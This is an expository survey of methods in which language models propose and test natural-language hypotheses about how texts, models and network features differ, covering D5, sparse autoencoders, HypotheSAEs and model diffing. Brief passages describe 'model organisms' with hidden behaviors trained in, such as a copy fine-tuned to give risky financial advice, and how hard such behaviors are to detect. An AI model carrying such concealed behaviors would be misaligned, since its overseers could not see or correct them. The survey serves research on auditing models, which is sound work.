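# Language models as generators of hypotheses about neural network behavior

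## What a machine-generated hypothesis is

In research on neural networks, a machine-generated hypothesis is a sentence in ordinary language that a language model writes about how a network behaves, after reading samples of the behavior. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a copy that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) on risky financial advice. Both models answered the same 1,000 prompts. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers pair by pair and condensed the recurring differences into single sentences. One was that the fine-tuned copy's responses are "significantly shorter and more concise". Token counts supported this hypothesis, with the copy's answers averaging 68.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the original's averaging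 495.8.

The fine-tuning was not meant to make the model brief, and a test for bad financial advice would not have detected that change. Researchers want hypotheses of this kind mainly because they can reveal such unplanned effects. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, so it measures only what its makers thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model by editing its weights directly. Its results barely changed on a standard personality benchmark, which uses only the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". But in longer answers, the edited model repeatedly drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital,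 so the edits had probably affected more than the facts they were meant to change.

Reading the answers would have revealed this too, but there are usually too many to read. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 answers to each of 4,714 prompts, more than 140,000 in total, for one round of experiments on a single model. The problem is worse inside a network, where a researcher may face many thousands of internal units with no obvious place to start.

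Researchers use machine-generated hypotheses to compare two collections of text, compare two models, describe where a model fails, and describe what its internal components respond to. In most of these tasks, the language model is given two groups of texts and has to identify what is true more often of one group than of the other. The groups can be the answers of two models, the inputs a model gets wrong and those it gets right, or the inputs that activate an internal component and those that do not.

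### Proposing, then testing

Most of the systems work in two stages. A language model, the proposer, reads some samples and writes candidate hypotheses. Then a validator, which may be a person or another model, goes through samples one at a time and decides whether each hypothesis holds. In the first system of this kind, described in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), the proposer received five texts from each of two collections, and the resulting hypotheses were checked on 400 random pairs. The test was separate partly because the GPT-3 model they used could not take a longer prompt. Models now accept far more text, but a hypothesis can still fit the samples in the prompt by chance, so there is still reason to test it separately.

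Suppose two collections of texts do not differ, and half the texts in each mention food. If we draw five texts from each, the chance that at least four of the first five mention food is 6/32, and the chance that at most one of the second five does is also 6/32. The chance of both, which would make food look like a clear mark of the first collection, is about 3.5%. But a text has hundreds of properties, and the proposer can pick whichever ones stand out. Among a hundred independent properties like this one, three or four on average will look like real differences, and counting again on the same ten texts would confirm them all.

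So the test needs held-out data, which the proposer never saw. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split each collection in half, gave the system one half to explore and kept the other for the final check. A model's answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so if some fall on each side of the split, the test data are not really new. Pope and colleagues therefore split model outputs by prompt, keeping all the answers to one prompt together.

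In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several methods in which a language model queries another model and reports the patterns it judges to be there, without testing them. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are false, ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The tasks were narrow, such as finding when an image model draws cats of a certain color or when recipes are longer in French than in English. The true patterns weren't known, so the rates were estimated by repeating each finding with 100 new queries. A difference as large as the sevenfold gap in answer length above would probably show up even with much sloppier methods. Still, the error rates are high enough that an untested hypothesis from a language model deserves little weight.

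Because people are slow and expensive, the validator is usually a prompted language model, called a judge. In the study by Kempf and colleagues, the judge receives a hypothesis, a prompt and two answers in random order, but no information about which model the hypothesis favors. It picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. Judges make mistakes, so Pope and colleagues treat theirs as a noisy measuring instrument. They hide which model wrote each text and test whether the judge's scores separate the two models by more than chance would.

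### Hypotheses about the inside of a network

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron is a unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A hypothesis about a neuron is a claim that some kind of input, such as text about the military, makes the activation large.

Neurons make awkward subjects, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations in a form that is easier to describe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard construction. The autoencoder takes a list of activations x, encodes it as a new list z, and then rebuilds from z an approximation x̂ of the original. The list z can be much longer than x, but nearly all its entries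 have to be zero for any one input. One way to get this is to train the autoencoder to minimize

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, so every nonzero entry increases the loss, by an amount that depends on λ. The idea behind this penalty is that all the text on the internet covers a huge number of subjects, but any one sentence involves only a few.

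Each entry of z is called a feature. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The autoencoder does not label them, so a language model proposes a label for each feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that do not. A label such as "Arabic text" is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, and one way to test it is to measure how well a model can predict the feature's activations from the label alone.

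### What makes a hypothesis testable

A validator checks one text at a time, so the easiest hypotheses to test are predicates, which are true or false of a single text. For example, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used "mentions family", which is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". Few readers would disagree with those judgments. Some useful claims, such as "is longer", compare two texts, and these are not much harder to test. Claims that bundle several statements together are harder. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues tended to produce completions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The second statement describes a whole group, so no single text can confirm it. They used a crude fix, cutting the completion off at the first comma or period.

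Vague predicates fail because the validator cannot apply them consistently. Kempf and colleagues asked a judge whether answers assumed that the user was a woman. Two travel articles about Morocco advised modest dress, "especially for women". The judge counted one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral. It is hard to say which verdict was wrong, so the predicate is as much at fault as the judge.

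A clear predicate can also be too narrow or too broad. "Uses the | character more often" is easy to check but tells a reader little, while "produces better responses" is too broad to act on. Kempf and colleagues measure part of this by giving each hypothesis two scores. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies to either answer, and accuracy is how often it points to the right model when it applies. In a comparison of two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the hypothesis that the newer one uses tables applied to 11.4% of held-out prompts and was right 96.5% of the time. The broader hypothesis that it structures its answers with headings and sections applied to 87.4% and was right 70.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Which hypothesis is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know.

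A hypothesis also has to describe a pattern. One surprising answer from a model is only an example, and Madras and colleagues insist on the difference because a system that collects examples easily treats single cases as rules. Their hypotheses each include a condition and a number, such as that a model asked to summarize a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. This makes it fairly clear what would refute them.

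To test a method for generating hypotheses, rather than a single hypothesis, researchers plant a known difference and check whether the method finds it. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues had a language model write pairs of text collections in which, for example, one leaned toward sports and the other toward art. Pope and colleagues gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction to adopt a certain personality. When the planted difference is an unusual behavior trained into a model, researchers call that model a model organism. The copy of Qwen that gives risky financial advice is an example.

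Planted differences may be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small model organisms with seven training techniques. The way a hidden behavior was trained in strongly affected how easily methods that look inside a model could find it, and the more realistic kinds of training often made it harder to find. Recovering planted differences is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, and its success rate on them may well overstate how well it finds natural ones.

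### Present, predictive, causal

"The new model gives shorter answers" can be taken to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The hypothesis that one model gives shorter answers can mean that its answers to the prompts at hand are shorter, which counting tokens is enough to check. It can also be a prediction that its answers to new prompts will be shorter. Kempf and colleagues tested this prediction on 500 held-out prompts. The judge found that the hypothesis applied to 82.6% of them, and in those cases it picked out the right model 94.2% of the time. The prompts came from the same dataset of chatbot conversations as the first thousand, so the result covers ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence about other uses, such as long programming tasks.

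The sentence can also include a claim about the cause. Fine-tuning is the only difference between the two models, but comparing them doesn't show which property of the training examples mattered. The examples were risky, and they may also have been short. Either explanation would fit both models' answers equally well. A third copy of the model, trained on equally risky advice written out at length, could distinguish the two explanations.

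Comparing two collections of text often provides even less evidence. When Zhong and colleagues compared happy moments described by women and by men, their system proposed that the women's more often "mention children or family", and the difference also appeared in held-out data. But Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention people of every kind more often, including relatives, so the result doesn't show that family matters more to them.

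Testing a causal claim requires an intervention, which means changing the supposed cause, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the behavior changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misread a small piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. One hypothesis was that the parameter names had misled it, since "max" suggests an upper limit. To test this, the researchers renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers before the change and 1 of 30 after it.

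That is strong evidence for a limited claim, that the names in the prompt drive the error. It doesn't show what happens inside Gemma when it processes those names, or what in its training made it so easy to mislead. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude both from their definition of an explanation.

Most published hypotheses have weaker support than this. Pope and colleagues say that a hypothesis which passes their held-out test helps to tell two models apart, but its clauses may not accurately explain why the models differ. Their hypotheses tend to be long, so a single clause may account for the test result while the others contribute nothing. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask that anyone explaining a change in a model's behavior state which claims rest on correlation and which on intervention.

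The value of these sentences depends on how they can be tested, how much each test can show, and whether they widen or narrow the range of explanations that researchers consider. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders can widen it. Most tests start from a concept that a person has named, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces concepts as its output, and these may include some that nobody would have thought to look for. Karvonen and colleagues are more skeptical of what the tools add. They took four published cases in which a method for reading a model's activations had suggested the cause of some odd behavior, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behavior. The models usually named the same cause within three guesses. Perhaps good hypotheses are easy to produce and the hard part is telling which one is right. Or perhaps language models suggest the same few kinds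 of cause as the people who use them, in which case a longer list of guesses would not help much. Four cases, all of them already solved, are not enough to decide between these explanations.

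## Finding how two collections of text differ

A researcher chooses two collections of text, such as the speeches of two presidents, and states the purpose of comparing them. A program then puts samples from each collection in a prompt and asks the proposer how they differ. The program rewrites the answers as predicates, scores each one on many more texts and drops those that score badly.

### Treating a sentence as a classifier

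The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues rests on a definition that turns an English description into a classifier. Let D₀ and D₁ be the two collections and s a description such as "is longer". The hypothesis is a function h(x₁, x₀) that equals 1 if people consider the text x₁ to be more s than the text x₀, and 0 if they don't. A majority vote among crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for small payments, settles each case. The quality of the hypothesis is its classification accuracy:

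CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

Here E is the average over random pairs, with x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀. Suppose we draw one text from each collection and, without knowing which is which, guess that the longer one came from D₁. CA is the share of these guesses that are right. A description that fits both collections equally well has a CA of about one half.

In practice, a question-answering model served as the validator. For each pair, it was asked whether the description s fit the text from D₁ better than the other text, then asked again with the texts swapped. The pair counted as 1 if the model answered yes only in the original order, 0 if it answered yes only after the swap, and one half if it gave the same answer both times. A model that always answers yes therefore gives every description the same score.

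The GPT-3 proposer could take only five texts from each collection, and when two collections overlap heavily, five random texts from each may not show how they differ. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to tell the collections apart, and ranked the texts by how confidently it classified them. They drew ten sets of samples from the top 5%, ten from the top 20% and ten from all the texts. The proposer generated two completions for each set, which gave 60 candidates. The validator scored these on random pairs of texts, which makes sense because a pattern that stands out in the top 5% may be rare in the rest. The system returned the five best candidates.

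They tested it on 54 datasets for which people had already described what set one class of texts apart. GPT-3 Curie, a model with 13 billion parameters, came close to the human description on 7% of the datasets. Adding the validator raised this to about 31%, and fine-tuning the proposer on 302 example hypotheses raised it to 61%. The larger GPT-3 Davinci reached 76%. A dataset counted as a success if any of the five descriptions came close. The researchers themselves rated the descriptions, without knowing which system had written them.

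The human descriptions weren't always better. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which is how the dataset's makers had collected them.

In a dataset of spam messages, the system found that the spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". This is only a fact about the dataset, but it suggests a hypothesis about any network trained on it. Zhong and colleagues gave a classifier trained on the dataset ten of their own messages that contained links, and it labeled all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it labeled none as spam.

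### Stating a goal

Two large collections usually differ in many ways, and most of the differences are uninteresting. If we compare high-scoring student essays with low-scoring ones to learn about style, the hypothesis "achieves higher scores" is true by definition and useless. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues built a second system, D5, whose prompt includes a description of what the user wants to know.

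D5 also scores hypotheses differently. It judges one text at a time, where the earlier system judged pairs. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that the predicate h is true of the text x, averaged over three crowdworkers. The validity of h is then

V(h) = (average of T over collection A) − (average of T over collection B)

If 50% of the texts in A clearly mention family and 30% of those in B do, V is 0.2. A V of 0 means no difference, and a V of 1 means the predicate separates the collections perfectly.

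Scoring single texts only works if the hypothesis is a predicate, meaning it can be true or false of one text, but proposers tend to write comparisons. When D5 compared popular entries in Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang, with other entries, the proposer wrote that the popular ones were "more likely to include slang or colloquial terms", which can't be judged from a single entry. The program looks for comparative words and uses GPT-3 to remove them, which leaves "includes slang or colloquial terms".

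Some misleading predicates are harder to catch. When comparing reviews of American Airlines and Delta, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Hardly any Delta review would mention American Airlines' staff, so the predicate would seem to show a difference even if the staff of both airlines were equally rude.

A full run on one problem goes as follows:

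1. The program takes up to 25 texts from each collection, starting with those a classifier finds easiest to tell apart. It balances them so that no single word is much more common on one side, because the proposer would otherwise report word counts that a far simpler program could find.
2. GPT-3 reads the texts and the goal and lists hypotheses. The program repeats this with new samples until it has 60.
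3. Flan-T5, a smaller open model that Zhong and colleagues had fine-tuned on 3,138 crowdworker ratings, checks the hypotheses text by text. This gives V′, the same difference as V but with a machine's verdicts in place of people's.
4. The program drops every hypothesis for which a t-test gives a p-value above 0.001. It then swaps the two collections and starts again.

To see what the goal and the validator contributed, they wrote 300 problems with planted differences. In each, the collections differed in two ways, and the goal asked about only one of them. For example, the collection that leans toward sports might be entirely in English, and the one that leans toward art entirely in French. If the goal asks about topics, "is in English" is true and still counts as wrong. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's single answer matched the planted difference this often:

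| | Goal stated | Goal withheld |
|---|---|---|
| With validator | 27% | 15% |
| Without validator | 8% | 5% |

The validator made more difference than the goal. Without it, the system returned a random candidate, and most candidates were poor. An answer counted as correct only if it meant the same as the planted one. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted similar answers, accuracy was 53% with goal and validator and 24% with neither. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison between the four conditions is more informative than the 27% figure. Every problem contained a wrong answer that was more conspicuous than the right one, so the test probably exaggerates how much a goal helps in ordinary use.

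A check on real data avoids that last problem. Zhong and colleagues drew 100 problems from their set of 675, which covered texts ranging from airline reviews to rap lyrics. For each problem, they took two hypotheses that an earlier model, text-davinci-003, had written when given the goal and two it had written without it. Three of the researchers rated the relevance of all 400 hypotheses without knowing which were which. They gave the top rating to 79% of those written with the goal and 52% of those written without it. Crowdworkers also rated the hypotheses written with the goal higher, but by much less. On a scale from 0 to 2, their averages were 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without, compared with the researchers' 1.68 and 1.20. The researchers had written the goals themselves and knew best what they meant. Stating a goal very likely makes the hypotheses more relevant, but the size of the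 improvement depends on who rates them.

### When people check the machine's estimate

Across the 675 problems, D5 produced 3,296 hypotheses that passed its own test. Paying crowdworkers to check them all was too expensive, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 by hand and spent about $1,500 estimating their V on held-out texts. Of these, 13 passed after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. This pass rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 are true, because Zhong and colleagues had picked hypotheses that looked relevant and likely to pass.

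One of the 13 came from presidential speeches on immigration. A text from Obama more often "argues for a path forward to promote the fair and just treatment of immigrants" than a text from Trump does. Flan-T5 gave this difference a V′ of 0.35, more than twice the crowdworkers' V of 0.16. In a hundred texts from each president, Flan-T5 would classify about 35 more of Obama's than Trump's as fitting the description, and the crowdworkers would classify about 16 more.

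The machine's p-value for this hypothesis was about 10⁻⁷³, which didn't reveal the problem. A p-value accounts for chance in which texts were sampled, an effect that becomes very small with enough texts, but not for the validator's mistakes, which don't shrink as the sample grows.

V′ was larger than V for all 13 hypotheses. The averages were 0.29 and 0.12. The published figures don't show why, but there are at least three plausible reasons:

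- Flan-T5 may have been too generous to texts that only fit the general drift. The crowdworkers had explicit instructions against this. "Really love the flight!!", for example, doesn't satisfy "mentions that the breakfast is good on the plane".
- Crowdworkers could answer "likely yes" or "neutral", which pulls their averages toward the middle and makes V smaller.
- Choosing hypotheses by V′ favors those on which the validator happened to err in the right direction.

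V′ was better for ranking hypotheses than for estimating the size of a difference. Its rank correlation with V was 71%, although this was based on only 13 pairs and the ranking still contained large errors. V′ was 0.35 for D5's hypothesis that tweets by bots use keywords about business and finance more often than tweets by people, and 0.27 for the hypothesis that headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more than those from 2019. Human judgments reversed the order, giving 0.08 and 0.21. Zhong and colleagues call V′ informative but unreliable, which seems right. It is useful for deciding which hypotheses to look at, but not for reporting how big a difference is.

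Another of the 13 concerned the errors of two neural networks. Both did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first network had learned from the MNLI dataset, and the second from SNLI, which consists of image captions. Zhong and colleagues compared the MNLI examples that only the first network got right with those that only the second got right. The predicate "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech" separated the two groups, with a V′ of 0.24 and a V of 0.08.

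They suggest that the network trained on MNLI copes better with informal language because MNLI covers more genres. But they also report that informal texts were more common where that network was wrong, which would mean it copes worse. One of these statements is presumably a slip. The direction of the difference matters more than the exact score to anyone who wants to use the result.

### Fitting several predicates together

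D5 scores each hypothesis separately, so its list can include the same finding in several paraphrases, all with high scores. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, instead fitted a whole set of predicates at once, as the parameters of a statistical model. Each predicate φ turns a text x into a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is true of x. To compare two collections, the model is a logistic regression, which for two classes we can write as

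log-odds that x comes from A = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)

The weights w are numbers, and each predicate φ is an English sentence. A predicate is worth including only if it improves the fit of a model that already contains the others. A paraphrase of an existing predicate adds almost nothing, because its column of ones and zeros is nearly identical to that predicate's column.

The weights are routine to fit, but the predicates are hard, because the usual method changes each parameter slightly to see whether the fit improves, and a predicate like "discusses sports" can't be changed slightly. Zhong and colleagues solve this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They substitute a direction in the space of embeddings for each predicate and adjust it gradually until the model fits well. They then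 sort a sample of texts by how closely each one matches that direction, and a language model reads the sorted list and proposes predicates that describe what the closest matches have in common. After that, the program repeatedly replaces the least useful predicate with a better one.

They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a predicate covers most of the right texts and few wrong ones. On five datasets with known topics, where the task was to group the texts, the full method averaged 0.64. Simply asking a language model for predicates gave 0.27. Leaving out the adjustable directions reduced the score to 0.56, and leaving out the repeated replacement reduced it to 0.53.

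They also used the method to test whether two chatbots that users of a public comparison site rated about equally, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus, were equally good at everything. The two collections were the queries on which users preferred Llama's answer and those on which they preferred Claude's. According to the fitted predicates, Llama did better when a query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it was technical or contained code. The people who ran the site had reached the same conclusion by hand.

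The method is slow because a language model has to check every candidate against every text. Zhong and colleagues also report that the predicates are still sometimes redundant.

### Choosing the features before the words

In the 2024 method, numbers already do much of the searching, and the words come afterward. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, went further with a method called HypotheSAEs. It looks for whatever in a text predicts some outcome, such as the party of a speaker or the number of clicks on a headline. If the outcome is which collection a text came from, this is the same task as before. The method has three steps:

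1. **Make the features.** The program computes an embedding of each text, a list of 1,536 numbers, and trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists. The result is roughly a thousand features. This autoencoder describes the texts themselves and has no access to the activations of the model that wrote them.
2. **Select the features that predict the outcome.** With y for the outcomes, Z for the table of feature activations and β for a list of weights, the program minimizes (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁. (For outcomes with two values it uses a logistic version.) The second term is the same kind of penalty that can keep an autoencoder sparse, and it pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The program adjusts λ until the desired number of features is left, for example 20.
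3. **Put the selected features into words.** GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strongly active and ten on which it is only weakly active, and writes a label for the difference. It does this three times. A smaller model then applies each label to 200 texts, and the program keeps the label that best reproduces the feature's behavior.

The language model does not influence which differences the program selects, and only describes them. This is safe only if the label is accurate, and Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much an inaccurate one can cost. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without some property. Then

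S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the label and without the feature). Precision is how often the feature is active when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a gap of 0.30 and, like its label, is absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so the label has a gap of at least 0.19. If precision is only 0.7, δ is about 0.32 and the bound guarantees nothing.

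HypotheSAEs had the highest average F1 on three tasks with planted topics. BERTopic, an older kind of program that sorts texts into topics, came second, 0.06 behind. The jointly fitted predicates of Zhong and colleagues were 0.36 behind, and a method that prompts a language model directly was 0.40 behind.

Movva and colleagues also ran the methods on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, testing 20 hypotheses per method on each dataset. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the other three methods. The test put all 20 of a method's hypotheses for a dataset into one regression, so paraphrases of the same finding would not have raised its count.

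HypotheSAEs needed 10 to 100 times less computation than the two methods that rely on language models throughout. For the congressional speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and about $70 for the jointly fitted predicates, even though it used 114,000 speeches rather than 20,000. But BERTopic took only three minutes and cost 19 cents, and on one of the planted tasks its F1 was only 0.02 lower. BERTopic may be good enough when the differences are mostly about topics.

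The model GPT-4o-mini judged which held-out texts satisfied each hypothesis. The count of 45 is therefore more like V′ than V, and D5's results are a reason to be careful about the sizes of these effects. Still, some of the hypotheses are clearly more informative than earlier findings. An earlier study of the same speeches found that the phrase "oil companies" was characteristic of Democrats, but not what Democrats said about those companies. HypotheSAEs produced a hypothesis that includes their stance, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

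### Words first or features first

D5 starts with words, since the proposer writes sentences that the program then counts, while HypotheSAEs starts with features. The main advantage of starting with words is that the user can specify which differences matter. A method that selects features picks up anything that distinguishes the collections, even if it is irrelevant to the user. Zhong and colleagues saw an extreme case when they looked for a difference in topic between an English and a German collection using naive Bayes, a classical method that finds the most distinctive words. It returned words like "the" and the German "die". Starting with words also requires no autoencoder, and the proposer can describe any difference it detects, whereas an autoencoder is limited to the features it has learned.

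Starting with features lets the program count across the whole collection before anything depends on a language model's guess. A proposer sees only a few dozen texts at a time, so its report can depend on which texts it sees. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. A language model that read the whole set found the combinations in some orderings of the texts but missed them in others, even at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. Counting which features occurred together recovered the combinations.

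Jiang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on collections of answers from different chatbots. They used an existing autoencoder, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, with about 61,000 labeled features. They counted how often each feature occurred in each collection and kept the 200 whose frequencies differed most. A language model then relabeled these features and summarized them in at most ten hypotheses. When a judge checked the hypotheses against every answer, they captured larger differences on average than hypotheses from language models alone, and they cost two to eight times less to find.

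The features also produced specific hypotheses, such as asking a clarifying question, while language models produced broad ones, such as flawed reasoning. A specific habit is easier to verify than a broad quality but may matter less, so the size of the gap is not the only thing to consider. Feature labels can also fail to describe the relevant difference. When Jiang and colleagues planted a change to an "organized" tone, one of the top features was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

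Starting with features also fixes the list of possible hypotheses in advance. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses this fixed list to test every feature while limiting the chance of more than a few false findings. A language model then names the features that pass. It's hard to give the same guarantee when a proposer picks promising hypotheses after reading the data.

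The evidence favors starting with features when the collection is large and the question is open, but starting with words makes more sense when the question is specific. Starting with features doesn't rule out a specific goal, since Jiang and colleagues leave the final selection to a language model, which could be given the goal at that point.

### Differences that a third variable hides

All these methods can find a real difference that has an uninteresting cause. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks. Mentions of them help to predict a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, not because the topic itself is partisan.

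A third variable can also hide a difference completely. Suppose a new chatbot writes longer answers than the old one to programming questions and shorter answers to casual ones. If the two effects are equally large and both kinds of question are equally common, the average difference in length is zero. V for "is a long answer" would also be close to zero, and the hypothesis would fail the test despite the large difference in length within each kind of question. We have to compare answers to each kind of question separately to find the difference.

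Xu and colleagues planted reversals of this kind in summaries of bills from the US Congress. Before 2011, five subjects belonged to collection A and five others to collection B, and after 2011 the two groups switched collections. HypotheSAEs' ordinary feature selection recovered the planted subjects with an F1 of 0.36. The researchers then added a column to the regression for each feature, equal to the feature's activation before 2011 and zero afterward. This allowed a feature to indicate collection A in one period and collection B in the other, and raised F1 to 0.58. A language model that labeled examples taken directly from the planted groups reached 0.79.

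Telling a language model about the third variable was much less effective. When the proposer was given each bill's period, its F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.27 without it. The extra information did not consistently help across different sample sizes or with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Starting with features has a clear advantage here because the third variable can be held fixed in a regression, rather than only mentioned in a prompt.

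The drawback of the extra columns is that they double the number of quantities to estimate, or more than double it if there are several variables. When the difference has the same direction in every group but the group of interest is rare, Xu and colleagues use a simpler correction. They subtract each group's average from the features and the outcomes, and give more weight to the rare groups. This raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.53 in their most unbalanced test, but it didn't help when the difference reversed direction between groups.

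Xu and colleagues tried the simpler correction on congressional speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, and asked two experts in each field to rate the hypotheses. Those that only the corrected method found averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those that only the uncorrected method found. These ratings are weak evidence because each group had just five hypotheses. No expert assessed the method for reversals, which the researchers expect to be rare in practice.

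The researcher has to know which variable to hold fixed, because the method can't find it. Holding it fixed also doesn't make the remaining difference causal. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a way to give language models part of the work of finding such variables. One model proposes hypotheses, and another tests them statistically and reports possible confounds, third variables that could explain the result. The proposer's instructions are then to refine the same hypothesis to address the confound rather than move on to a new one.

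## Finding how two models behave differently

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between models. A researcher can give two models the same prompts, so differences in their answers can't be due to the subjects of the prompts. Most methods begin with a prompt bank, a fixed set of prompts that both models answer. A language model can then read the answers in pairs and list the differences, or a program can count features in them. A newer approach has a language model write its own prompts instead of using a prompt bank.

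These methods need only the models' answers, not their weights, so an outside tester can use them on any newly released model that people can query.

### Listing the differences pair by pair

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024) describes an early system of this kind. Its hypotheses are axes, such as formal to friendly tone. The proposer, GPT-4o, read 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and listed the axes on which the answers differed. A program merged the duplicates. Two other models then judged new pairs of answers on each axis, scoring a pair 1 if model A's answer was higher, −1 if it was lower, and 0 if the answers were equal or the axis didn't apply.

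The average of these scores measures how well an axis separates the models. If A's answer is friendlier on 60% of prompts and less friendly on 20%, the average is 0.4. The program dropped axes that scored below 0.05 and axes on which the two judges barely agreed. It then trained a simple classifier to use the remaining axes to guess which model had written which answer. Finally, it gave GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier got wrong and asked it for new axes. This last step is useful when one conspicuous difference hides others.

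The system compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, all now old models, on conversations from a public comparison site. It found that Llama joked more, used more bold and italics, and commented less on ethics. Ten such axes identified the model in 80% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ten generic axes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers reached 72%, so most of the ability to tell the models apart came from differences that a language model could list in advance. Both lists predicted which answer users preferred with around 60% accuracy.

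Dunlap and colleagues also compared their system's findings with those of people. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had described how answers from GPT-3.5 differed from human ones. The system recovered most of the annotators' observations, but it missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts. The researchers attribute this to the proposer, which was itself a GPT model and had similar weaknesses. They also report that repeated runs can produce different axes, so a single run may miss some differences.

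The pipeline of Kempf and colleagues follows the same idea but reads far more of the data:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then converts the descriptions to embeddings and groups the similar ones into clusters.
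3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as a single hypothesis.
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions in the cluster had named. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of them, it discards the cluster.

A judge then checks the surviving hypotheses on the same 1,000 prompts, which removes those the original data don't support. The judge repeats the check on 500 held-out prompts.

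This version did hypothesize that the Qwen copy trained on risky financial advice often fabricates details. The judge found this hypothesis relevant to 39.1% of held-out prompts and picked the right model in 71.3% of those cases. Some of the errors may well be the judge's, because it was instructed to use only the texts in front of it and couldn't look anything up.

### Counting features in the answers

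Jiang and colleagues use their sparse autoencoder for most of the analysis of the models' answers, as described in the previous section. The model that processes the answers, which they call the reader model, doesn't have to be one of the models being compared.

The method extends easily to more than two models. To find what is unusual about one model, the program takes the share of that model's answers that contain a feature and subtracts the highest share among the other models. A feature therefore stands out only if that model shows it more often than every other model.

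The researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts and found, as their main result, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often. One prompt described eggs going into and out of a carton, then asked how many had "left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket, answered the question under several readings and asked for more context. According to the judge, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than the next-highest model, and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

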